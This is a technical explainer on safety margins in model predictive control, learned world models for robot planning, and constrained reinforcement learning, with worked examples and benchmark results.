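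A designer who chooses a small W to avoid these drawbacks may make it too small. Suppose the balancing robot meets a steady push of 0.2, twice the assumed maximum. If it keeps to its plan, the error settles at 0.4, and a plan that runs along the tightened limit of 0.8 takes the robot to 1.2, well outside the real limit. The guarantee no longer applies, and the solver may report success right up to the violation. The controller can detect the excess afterwards by computing x⁺ − 1.2x − u and comparing the result with 0.1. Similarly, a single braking step reveals the worn brakes, but by then the cart is too close to the wall to stop.

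### Allowing a small probability of failure

The worst disturbance may be so rare that preparing for it wastes much of the machine's ability. Stochastic MPC treats w as random and uses a *chance constraint*, which has to hold only with a chosen probability, for instance

P(xₖ ≤ 1) ≥ 0.95

Suppose w follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 and is independent from one step to the next. It falls outside ±0.1 about once in 22 steps. With the same feedback as before, the error e settles at a standard deviation of 0.05 / √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.058. A value drawn from a bell curve exceeds the mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so a margin of 0.095 satisfies the constraint. This is less than half the worst-case margin of 0.2.

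The 95% applies to each step separately. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% risk of violating the limit, the probability of at least one violation is 64%. A robot that runs along its tightened limit for an hour, at ten steps a second, violates the real limit in about 1,800 of its 36,000 steps. That rate may be fine for a comfort margin, but not for the distance to a person.

A designer who wants a 95% chance of no violations over a whole run can divide the remaining 5% among the steps. This works because the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps, whether or not the violations are independent. In a 20-step run, each step is allowed a 0.25% chance of violation, which requires a margin of 0.16. For the hour-long run the margin is 0.27, more than in the worst-case design, because a bell curve has no largest value. The reliability of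 that margin depends on how well the bell curve describes events that happen about once in 700,000 steps, and few engineers have the data to check this.

Model errors are also rarely independent from one step to the next, since a fault such as worn brakes affects every step. If one cart in twenty has worn brakes, the fleet can satisfy a 95% constraint even though that cart overruns every time it stops. The constraint also treats a one-millimetre overrun and a full-speed collision as equal failures. A stochastic controller still needs a fallback, because an unbounded disturbance can push the machine into a state from which no plan is acceptable.

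### Learning how wrong the model is

Both methods need a description of the error, and data can supply it. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) fits a model to measurements and turns a bound on its error into a disturbance set that is valid only over a stated operating range. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) updates the disturbance set while the controller runs, rescaling and shifting a tube computed beforehand instead of constructing a new one. If the balancing robot's data supported a bound of 0.05 instead of 0.1, its tube would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1. Köhler and colleagues cite a review by Hewing and colleagues (2020) for methods that learn the model itself during operation.

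A single bound for all situations has to cover the model's largest errors, so it is wider than necessary where the model is accurate. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. σ is small near recorded data and large far from them. If a cart has braked a hundred times from 5 m/s but never from 10 m/s, a margin based on σ is narrow at the lower speed and wide at the higher one.

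Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, combined such a model with robust MPC. They start from a rough physical model h and learn its unknown error g. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the inequality

|g − μ| ≤ βσ

holds for all states and actions at once. The factor β depends on how much noise the measurements contain, how much the data can reveal about g, and how irregular g may be. From this bound the controller computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state, then one that contains the state after that, and so on. Each ellipsoid also covers the error from approximating h by a linear function. Without feedback the ellipsoids soon become uselessly large, as in the balancing example, so Koller and colleagues plan feedback rules that shrink them.

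A plan is acceptable if all its ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies in a terminal set, which Koller and colleagues call the safe region. If the solver finds no new plan, that set's controller serves as the backup. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the machine stays within its limits at all times, which is a stronger guarantee than a chance constraint at each step. Koller and colleagues also do not assume that model errors at different steps are independent.

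The guarantee has two main premises. The designer must know a safe region and a backup controller that works there despite the model's error, which Koller and colleagues concede are hard to find in general. The designer must also know a limit on how irregular g is. Suppose a cart has braked at many points on a dry floor, with a small icy patch between them. A Gaussian process that assumes grip varies smoothly will give the patch a narrow margin, and the cart will slide outside the predicted ellipsoids.

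Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, whose dynamics the controller had to explore without letting it fall over. The rough model had the wrong mass and no friction, and learning started from 25 measurements in the safe region. With a horizon of one step, the controller could go only one step outside that region and soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best. At five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region, and the controller became too cautious to explore well. Longer horizons overtook short ones once the data had narrowed the margins. The experiment did not quite satisfy the theory's conditions. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative, and they derived the safe region from the pendulum's true dynamics, which a designer would not know for an unknown machine.

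Many other Gaussian-process controllers use chance constraints and only approximate how uncertainty spreads over several steps. Koller and colleagues note that these controllers often work well in practice but have no proof of safety.

### Margins for a model that sees through a camera

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that Gaussian processes cope poorly with large amounts of data. Models that predict from camera images are usually neural networks, which have no error formula like βσ. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) still use a neural network for robust MPC in *Pixels to Proofs*. An encoder compresses camera images into a latent state (10 to 24 numbers in their safety tests), and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

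This raises a problem that the cart did not have. Nobody knows how to write "keep the gripper below 9 cm" in terms of those 24 numbers. Nath and colleagues therefore train a classifier c on labelled images, so that it gives safe latent states higher scores than unsafe ones. At step k the planner requires

c(zₖ) ≥ η + τₖ

where zₖ is the planned latent state. The margin η allows for unsafe states that the classifier takes for safe ones, and τₖ allows for the width of the tube at that step. Nath and colleagues set η and the size of the prediction errors by conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from recorded cases so that a new case of the same kind exceeds it with at most a chosen probability. For a plan of T steps with a permitted failure probability of δ, each step gets δ/T. The optimisation chooses the path and the feedback together, and a further constraint keeps the whole tube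 in the region of latent space that the calibration data cover.

Simulated tests of the method ran 35 trials for each of three tasks. In the first, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. The planner obeyed the limit in 94% of trials with margins and in 31% without them. In the second, two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. All trials were safe with margins, and 69% were safe without them. In the third, a two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, and it did so in every trial with or without margins. In the rope task, the margins made the planner less reliable at reaching the goal, which it did in 89% of trials. A planner with no safety constraints reached the goal every time, but only 54% of its trials were safe.

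The theorem behind the method says that the latent state stays in the tube for the length of one plan with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It rests on several premises:

- The prediction errors during operation are of the same kind as those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues took these data from the expert rollouts that had also trained the model, whereas the planner chooses actions of its own.
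- The feedback keeps the latent state in the tube when the network's dynamics are replaced by a linear approximation around the planned path. The theorem includes no margin for the error of that approximation.
- The error sets computed along the planned path are large enough to cover those at the states the robot really visits.

If any of these fails, the latent state can leave the tube while the planner still predicts a safe path. A robot can also stay in its tube and still be unsafe if the classifier has mislabeled the states there. The plans covered only five to ten steps, so the probability for a whole task is lower than for one plan. Nath and colleagues also set the permitted error rate to 0.4 in the rope task, so the theorem guarantees a probability of 60% at best. The perfect safety record in that task is therefore an experimental result well beyond what they proved.

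The robust planner has not yet controlled a real robot. Nath and colleagues moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used the version without the tube or safety constraints. In simulation, the robust planner needed 0.36 seconds per step for the cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope, in tasks recorded at one step every 0.05 seconds.

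## Planning with a learned model

One kind of planner replaces the equations of motion with a neural network trained on recorded movements and takes a picture of the finished result as its goal. It searches for actions that the network predicts will make the scene look like the picture. Such planners usually have no constraints or margins, but Nath and colleagues added both.

### Learning the dynamics from recordings

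The training data are a log of transitions, each consisting of an image oₜ, the action aₜ the robot took, and the next image oₜ₊₁. A robot can record transitions while moving at random, while running an existing controller, or while a person steers it by remote control.

A network that predicts the next image pixel by pixel spends much of its capacity on details such as the grain of the table. Most recent planners therefore use an encoder and a predictor of latent states, as Nath and colleagues do:

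zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, compress an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into a latent state of 192 numbers. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the image that really came next, averaged over the log:

L_pred = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

If both networks learn at once, this loss has a useless minimum. An encoder that turns every image into the same vector makes the next latent state perfectly predictable, so the loss is zero, but the latent state then contains nothing about the scene. Researchers call this collapse. PlaNet prevents it by also training a network to reconstruct the image from the latent state, which is impossible if all latent states are equal. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, instead took a finished image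 encoder, DINOv2, and kept it fixed, so that only the predictor learns. Maes and colleagues train both networks and add a second term:

L = L_pred + 0.1 × R

R measures how much the distribution of latent states in a training batch differs from a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Maes and colleagues compute it by projecting the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and comparing each projection with a bell curve. If the encoder has collapsed, every projection is a single spike, which makes R large.

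### What the recordings must contain

The loss measures how well the model predicts the kinds of movement in the log. Maes and colleagues allow the recorded behaviour to be clumsy as long as it sufficiently covers the environment's dynamics, and Zhou, Pan and colleagues also assume sufficient coverage. Both teams tested their models on Push-T, a simulated task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The log for this task contains 20,000 expert episodes averaging 196 steps each, or nearly four million steps in total.

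A low loss does not prove that the training data covers enough situations. Suppose a log contains 10,000 reaches, all of which steer around the glass. The model can predict similar reaches almost perfectly without ever having seen a glass tip over. But a planner will also simulate reaches that go straight through the glass, and for those the model has to extrapolate. It may predict that the glass falls, that the glass slides aside, or that the gripper passes through it. Expert recordings provide little evidence about accidents because they contain few of them. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, the world model described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), learned from 23,000 recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts.

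Errors also build up over a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one. In training, the loss measures only single predictions that start from the encoding of a real image. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore adds a loss term that compares the end of a two-step rollout with the real latent state.

### Searching for a plan

To give the planner a task, a person supplies an image of the goal, o_g. The encoder turns it into a latent state z_g, and the cost of a plan with horizon H is the distance between this goal and the last predicted state:

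C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

There is no stage cost. Whatever happens on the way counts only if it leaves a trace in the final latent state.

The most common search method is the cross-entropy method (CEM). With the settings that Maes and colleagues use for Push-T, it works as follows:

1. Start with a bell curve for every number in the plan, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from these curves.
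3. Simulate each sequence with the model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
5. Give the bell curves the mean and variance of those 30 sequences.
6. Go back to step 2 until 30 iterations are complete, then return the mean as the plan.

One search simulates 9,000 sequences. Each sequence has 25 actions in five groups of five, and the model predicts one latent state per group, so a search needs 45,000 predictions. The robot executes all 25 actions before it plans again. If someone moves the block after the third action, the controller does not react until the plan is finished. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, executes only the first action of each plan.

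Suppose a gripper has to slide a cube 3 cm. The plan is a single number a, the length of the push in centimetres, and the model predicts a cost of (a − 3)². The planner draws six samples, −2.1, −0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.6, and keeps the best two, 1.2 and 2.6. The next bell curve therefore has a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.7. If the best two samples of the next draw are 2.7 and 3.1, the mean moves to 2.9 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.2.

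Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses all the samples instead of keeping the best few. If aᵢ is the i-th sampled sequence and Jᵢ its predicted cost, the new mean is the weighted average

a_new = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−Jᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/λ)

The temperature, λ, determines how much more weight the planner gives to better samples. In the cube example with λ = 1, the sample at 2.6 receives 95% of the weight, and the new mean is 2.53. With λ = 10, the worse samples receive more weight, and the new mean is only 1.13.

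Because both methods average plans, they can mix paths to the left of the glass with paths to the right and produce one that hits it. Later iterations usually settle on one side, but the planner still returns a mean that it has not simulated. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) confirms this for the released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. An engineer who wants the robot to reject bad plans should run the model once more on that mean before the robot moves. CEM is also not guaranteed to find the best plan, and Maes and colleagues note that it becomes harder to use as the number of actions grows.

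Because the predictor is a neural network, a planner can also calculate how the cost would change with each action and adjust all the actions together:

a ← a − η ∂C/∂a

where η is a small step size. This *gradient-based planning* uses more information per rollout than sampling does, but it can get stuck in a plan that is only better than its neighbours. Zhou, Pan and colleagues tried both methods with DINO-WM and got better results from CEM.

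### From ensembles to goal images

Planners of this kind learned from states before they learned from images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) presented PETS, which learns the dynamics of simulated machines from their states. It trains several networks on the machine's experience, and each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state instead of a single prediction. The width of a distribution reflects randomness in the world. Disagreement between the networks reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, because networks trained on the same transitions tend to differ more where data are scarce.

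PETS scores a plan by its average reward over many simulated futures, as *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains. To simulate each future, PETS draws a possible next state from the predicted distribution, feeds it back into the model with the next action, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn without a model.

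A planner that averages the predictions of an ensemble can choose a plan that one of the networks predicts will fail. Suppose a quick reach past the glass earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −10 if the glass breaks, and one of five networks predicts that it will break. The average predicted reward is 6. A slow reach that all five networks predict will be safe earns 5, so the planner chooses the quick one. A more cautious planner could use the same ensemble but reject every plan for which any network predicts broken glass.

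*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in DeepMind's MuZero as one that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning: the reward for the next move, the value of the resulting situation and a policy that suggests which moves to examine. It does not predict what the world will look like. MuZero reached superhuman performance in several difficult domains without access to their rules. But training does not require its latent state to represent anything that has no effect on these three predictions. For example, if breaking a glass does not reduce the reward, the latent state need not represent the glass.

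TD-MPC2, a planner for continuous movements from 2024, also learns from rewards. It simulates only a few steps and then adds a learned value for everything that comes later:

J = r(z₀, a₀) + … + r(z_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) + V(z_H)

(The full formula also gives later rewards less weight.) V plays the role of the terminal cost in model predictive control, but it has no proof of stability, and no terminal set keeps the machine within its limits. V will be low for a cart that can no longer stop in time only if the network learned from its training data that such states end badly.

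A model trained on rewards is tied to the tasks those rewards describe. DINO-WM avoids this by learning only the dynamics and taking the task from a goal image at run time. Zhou, Pan and colleagues used it to navigate simulated mazes, push objects, and move rope and loose particles. LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters, works the same way but trains its own encoder. It did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm.

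Maes and colleagues also tested what their latent states contain by training small networks to predict physical quantities from them. In the cube task, the predicted gripper positions had a correlation of 0.998 with the true values. For the gripper's angle about its vertical axis, the correlation was only 0.21, compared with 0.92 for the DINOv2 features. A planner that uses LeWorldModel therefore has little basis for choosing between gripper angles, even if one would make the gripper hit the glass.

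The model can help detect surprises after an action. Maes and colleagues altered recordings and compared the predicted latent states with the real ones. The prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but a sudden change of colour had no significant effect. A controller could use a large error as an alarm, just as a robust controller compares a measured disturbance with its assumed maximum. The alarm comes only with the next image, so it cannot stop the action that caused it.

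### A learned model on real robot arms

The tests of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel described above were in simulation, but V-JEPA 2-AC has also controlled real Franka arms. Its encoder learned from internet video and stays fixed. Its predictor, with about 300 million parameters, learned from less than 62 hours of video in DROID, a public dataset of remotely controlled robot arms. Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the hand's position, orientation and gripper opening. As in DINO-WM, the cost is the distance between the predicted latent state and that of the goal image, but it uses absolute differences instead of squared ones.

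Meta's researchers tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each. Every arm had one uncalibrated camera. For a grasp, the planner received a single goal image. For picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, it received three: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The comparison system was Octo, a vision-language-action model, which the researchers trained further on the whole of DROID. *V-JEPA 2* reports these success rates, averaged over the two laboratories:

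| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after training it to respond to robot actions. It reached the target position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. The comparison favoured V-JEPA 2-AC, which simulated 800 samples per iteration. Cosmos simulated 80 because it was slow, and even with 80 samples each action took four minutes.

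These results are good evidence that planning in latent space can work on a real arm in an unfamiliar room, but the exact percentages are less certain. A success rate of 65% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 82%, so the cup results for grasping and for pick-and-place do not clearly differ. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The model has to infer the direction of the arm's coordinate axes from the image, and it makes mistakes when the robot's base is out of view.

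In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead, and the person who supplied the three goal images had already worked out the order of events. Replanning after every action corrected many errors. In one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 cm to the side, but the model gave the lowest cost to one of about 5 cm. Several such movements still bring the hand to the target, and in the three reaching tasks that the researchers plotted, it always got within 4 cm. An error of that size is acceptable for reaching, but it exceeds the 2 cm clearance that the arm in the spoon example had to keep from the glass.

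The planner excludes hand movements of more than about 13 cm, because large movements were rare in the training data. This doesn't limit what a movement can cause, so a 10 cm movement can still knock over a glass.

### One future or several

Cosmos in that experiment took an action as input and generated the resulting video. Many world-action models work differently, and a smooth video of the future does not reveal whether the model has compared any alternatives. Lu and colleagues separate four predictions that such a model can learn:

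- a policy predicts an action from past images and an instruction
- forward dynamics predicts future images from past images and a given action
- inverse dynamics predicts which action leads from past images to given future images
- visual planning predicts future images from past images and an instruction

Only a forward dynamics model can predict what would happen if the robot took a particular action. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve the term "world model" for models whose predictions change with the robot's actions in a way that is useful for decisions.

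Some world-action models plan first and then act. UniPi, for example, generates a video of the task being done and then uses an inverse dynamics model to find matching movements. Because the video is generated before the action is chosen, it cannot show whether the inverse dynamics model has turned a good video into a bad movement. The Decoder describes a benchmark that checks whether generated videos lead to movements a robot can execute. Many models with convincing videos had success rates near zero.

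Other models, such as DreamZero, generate one future together with one action. To choose among several runs of such a model, the robot needs another component to compare the results.

The τ0 world model has one interface that proposes a chunk of 30 actions and another that simulates them. The simulator generates a video of the chunk's consequences and predicts how far the task will have progressed at each moment. Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *τ0-WM*, trained the model on about 27,300 hours of recordings from robots, handheld grippers and cameras worn by people. The simulator's training data include many failures, which carry negative scores.

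Before each movement, the first part proposes four chunks. The system adds noise to each chunk and measures how well the model can remove the noise. A small error means the chunk is typical of what the model has learned to do. If the best chunk passes a threshold, the robot executes it without any simulation. Otherwise, the simulator generates a future for each chunk and scores each future by the highest progress it reaches. The system then feeds the best future back to the first part, which generates a new chunk to match it, and the robot executes the new chunk.

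This procedure can let bad actions through in several ways. The robot executes typical actions without simulating them, but a typical action can be wrong in an unusual scene. A future in which the robot places the pen correctly and then knocks over the box can keep its high score, because only its peak score counts. The chunk that the robot executes is new, so it has never been simulated. And if all four futures are bad, the system still uses the best of them.

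Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on two tasks, putting a tissue or a pen into a box, with 20 single attempts at each. The robot succeeded in 43% of attempts without extra computation, in 50% when it chose the most typical of the four chunks, and in 60% when it also used the simulator. The increase with the simulator, from 20 to 24 successes out of 40, is encouraging but could easily be chance.

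The models in this section and the world-action models mentioned earlier therefore differ greatly in what they simulate before a robot moves:

| Model | Simulated before the movement | Compares alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, LeWorldModel, V-JEPA 2-AC | Hundreds of action sequences in each iteration | Yes |
| τ0-WM | Four action chunks, if the best one looks unreliable | Sometimes |
| Cosmos Policy | Outcomes of candidate actions, if used as a planner | In that mode |
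| DreamZero | One future together with one action | No |
| UniPi | One video, which then determines the action | No |
| Fast-WAM | Nothing | No |

### Ranking and refusing

A planner that compares alternatives can avoid a bad outcome without a rule against it. Suppose the goal image shows the spoon in the gripper and the glass upright. One plan reaches the spoon but knocks over the glass, which leaves a distance of 0.9 to the goal because the fallen glass does not match the image. A second plan goes around the glass but has not reached the spoon when the horizon ends, at a distance of 1.4. The planner chooses the first plan. With a longer horizon, it might have chosen the second, but only because that plan would have ended closer to the goal image.

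*Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning objective that consists only of the distance to the goal image, and reports that most recent latent world models use it. This distance is a cost that the planner minimizes, not a constraint that a plan must satisfy. The objectives in DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC have no term for a collision, a spill or a person's hand.

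A designer can add a penalty for such events, which here must exceed the 0.5 difference between the two plans. But if every sampled plan touches the glass, all of them carry the penalty, and the robot still executes the one with the best score. Tian and colleagues penalize adversarial plans, which the model predicts will succeed but which fail when the robot executes them. This penalty also makes the robot less likely to choose suspicious plans, but doesn't forbid them.

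To turn the ranking into a constraint, the planner must discard every sample that fails a test, whatever its cost. With CEM, if only 12 of 300 samples pass and the planner still keeps 30, it will refit its bell curves to a set that includes 18 failed sequences. The planner must also test the final mean. In a latent space, the test has to be learned, as Nath and colleagues' classifier is.

Unlike a quadratic program solver, sampling cannot prove that no acceptable plan exists, even with a perfect test. If none of CEM's 9,000 samples is acceptable, there may still be a safe plan that it did not sample. The algorithm that Maes and colleagues publish has no fallback for that case and always returns a plan after the last iteration.

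## Training a policy inside the model

A policy trained inside a learned model does all its simulated practice in advance, so it can choose each movement without the thousands of predictions a planner may need.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

Dyna, the design that Sutton tested in mazes, keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Each cycle has four steps:

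1. Take a real action a in state s, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Correct the estimate: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum is over all actions a′.
3. Store r and s′ in the model as its prediction for s and a.
4. Pick a state and an action from past experience, look up what the model predicts, and apply the correction from step 2 to that prediction. Repeat this n times.

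The number α sets the size of the corrections, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose five moves along a corridor lead to a reward of 1, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first trip changes only the estimate for the last move, because the other corrections use estimates that are still zero. Without step 4, the effect of the reward moves back one square per trip, so the agent needs five trips to fill in all five estimates. With enough simulated steps, it can fill them in (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66) after one trip.

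MBPO (model-based policy optimisation, 2019) replaces Dyna's stored table with an ensemble of neural networks, because no table can list every position of a robot arm. It trains its policy with Soft Actor-Critic on a mixture of real and simulated steps. To limit accumulated prediction error, MBPO starts its rollouts from real states recorded at every stage of the task and simulates only a few steps from each. With five-step rollouts, no simulated state is more than five predictions away from a real one, whereas a rollout from the start of a 100-step task would reach the end with 100 steps of accumulated error. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed about 300,000 real steps to do as well as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million.

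Dreamer trains its policy on trajectories simulated in latent space. It trains a world model on recorded experience, along with an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of a latent state. To train the actor, Dreamer encodes recorded observations into latent states, and the actor chooses actions for about 15 simulated steps from each one. The world model predicts the resulting latent states and rewards, and the critic estimates the rewards after the last step. The learning algorithm then makes actions with higher predicted totals more likely. When the agent acts in the real environment, it still encodes each observation, but it doesn't simulate alternatives.

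DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Dreamer 4, from later in 2025, collected diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned a world model from recordings of human players and practised inside that model. Collecting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. These are good results, but they come from a game, where mistakes do no real damage.

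On a robot, such practice makes bad actions less likely, but no rollout checks an individual action before the robot takes it.

### A limit on the average

Safety researchers often train such policies in a *constrained Markov decision process*, which gives the agent a cost to keep low besides the reward. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, define the problem as follows: find the policy that

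maximises E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

subject to E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ_c C(s₁, a₁) + γ_c² C(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

C is the cost of a step, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and d is the limit. The factor γ_c discounts future costs, as γ discounts future rewards. If γ_c is 1, the limit applies to the average number of collisions per episode.

This constraint applies to the average over all episodes, whereas in model predictive control every accepted plan must satisfy the constraint. A limit of 0.01 allows one collision in every hundred episodes, so an arm that fetches 1,000 spoons a day may hit ten glasses a day. The limit also allows a policy that hits the glass every time a kettle hides it, provided this happens in only one episode out of a hundred and the policy never hits the glass otherwise. Discounting allows even more collisions. With γ_c = 0.99, a collision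 at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a collision, so a policy whose collisions all come that late could have one in about every 13 episodes.

Suppose the arm can reach for the spoon quickly or slowly. A quick reach earns a reward of 10 but hits the glass 5% of the time, while a slow reach earns 8 and never hits it. With d = 0.01, the best permitted policy reaches quickly in one episode out of five. It earns 8.4 on average and hits the glass in 1% of episodes, the most that d allows.

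Most methods enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as an adjustable price for cost. If J is the expected reward and J_c the expected cost, the policy learns to maximise

J − λ(J_c − d)

and after each round of training the multiplier changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

The price therefore rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, with α = 100 and a starting price of zero, the policy first reaches quickly. Its cost exceeds the limit by 0.04, so the price rises by 4 per round. At a price of 40, quick and slow reaches are worth the same, because 10 − 40 × 0.05 = 8. Above 40, the policy reaches slowly, and the price falls by 1 per round until quick reaches are worth more again. Over many rounds the average cost settles at the limit, but the robot may receive a policy that hits the glass in 5% of episodes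 or in none, depending on when training stops. Real policies change more gradually than this one, and Latyshev and colleagues mention a variant, the PID Lagrangian, that damps the oscillation.

With the multiplier, the designer doesn't have to guess a penalty, but it cannot guarantee that any particular episode is safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says this limitation applies to both Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization, which instead restricts how far each update can change the policy. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider a limit on expected failures insufficient in many situations.

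Setting d to zero would close the gap in theory, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares methods under this limit and reports a probability of safety as well as the usual averages. But with d = 0, every collision permanently raises the multiplier, and when the multiplier is very large, a policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the task.

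### What constrained agents have achieved

Most comparisons use Safety Gym or its successor, Safety Gymnasium, in which simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons among hazards. LAMBDA (2022) trained policies there in world models, with the benchmark's usual limit of 25 units of cost per episode. It estimated a policy's cost using the more pessimistic of several models that fitted the data. SafeDreamer (2024), which aimed for nearly zero cost, combined Dreamer with a Lagrangian policy and a version of the cross-entropy method that gives priority to plans below a cost limit. Latyshev and colleagues credit it with the best results on Safety Gym's image-based tasks.

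Latyshev and colleagues' own system, SPOWL, builds on TD-MPC2 and adds predictions of cost. A Lagrangian method trains its policy with a limit of 0.1 on the predicted long-term cost. SPOWL also plans three steps ahead while it acts. It uses the plan instead of the policy's action only if its value functions predict at least as much reward and no more cost for the plan. Planning supplied more than 60% of the actions in their tests, so SPOWL's results do not come from the policy alone.

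The following results, each given as reward / cost per episode, come from tests after 5 million training steps in which every system received sensor readings instead of images:

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 (ignores cost) | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 |
| Point robot, harder goals | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 |
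| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 |
| Car, easier goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 |
| Ant, easier goals | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

On the easier goals with the point robot and the car, SPOWL removed almost all the cost and gave up little reward. On the buttons task, it lost more than two thirds of the reward by avoiding the hazards. PPO-Lagrangian, which trains without a model, exceeded its cost limit of 2 in four of these five tasks, so setting a low limit does not guarantee that training will meet it. SafeDreamer's zeros are hard to interpret. In the Ant task, it could not start collecting data because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and the Ant's episodes can end earlier.

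These figures also leave out what happened during training. SPOWL's average cost on the first task was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 units over 5 million steps. In a simulator, the only loss is computing time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring the agent to stay safe in every training episode, though it may earn little reward while it learns.

A three-step plan also needs a very low cost limit. Latyshev and colleagues calculate that if each plan may incur one unit of cost, a 200-step episode could accumulate about 70. SPOWL avoids a fixed limit by comparing plans with the average predicted cost of the policy's own proposals, so the threshold rises in situations where the policy is dangerous. If no plan qualifies, SPOWL falls back on the policy's proposals.

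*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same approach to vision-language-action models, which practice only in a video world model. The policy makes 16 attempts at a task from one starting image. The world model generates a video of each attempt, one network scores its progress, and another predicts the probability at each step of touching an obstacle. An attempt's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Training reinforces attempts whose reward minus λ times the risk score is above the group's average, and raises λ when the average risk score exceeds 0.2.

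On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles, the trained policy completed 64.5% of tasks, and 53.25% without a collision. The best earlier method completed 45% without a collision. The two methods were level at about 49.5% when the obstacles stood farther from the target but in the arm's path, an arrangement not seen in training. On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts at five tasks, and 70% without a collision, though the number of trials was modest.

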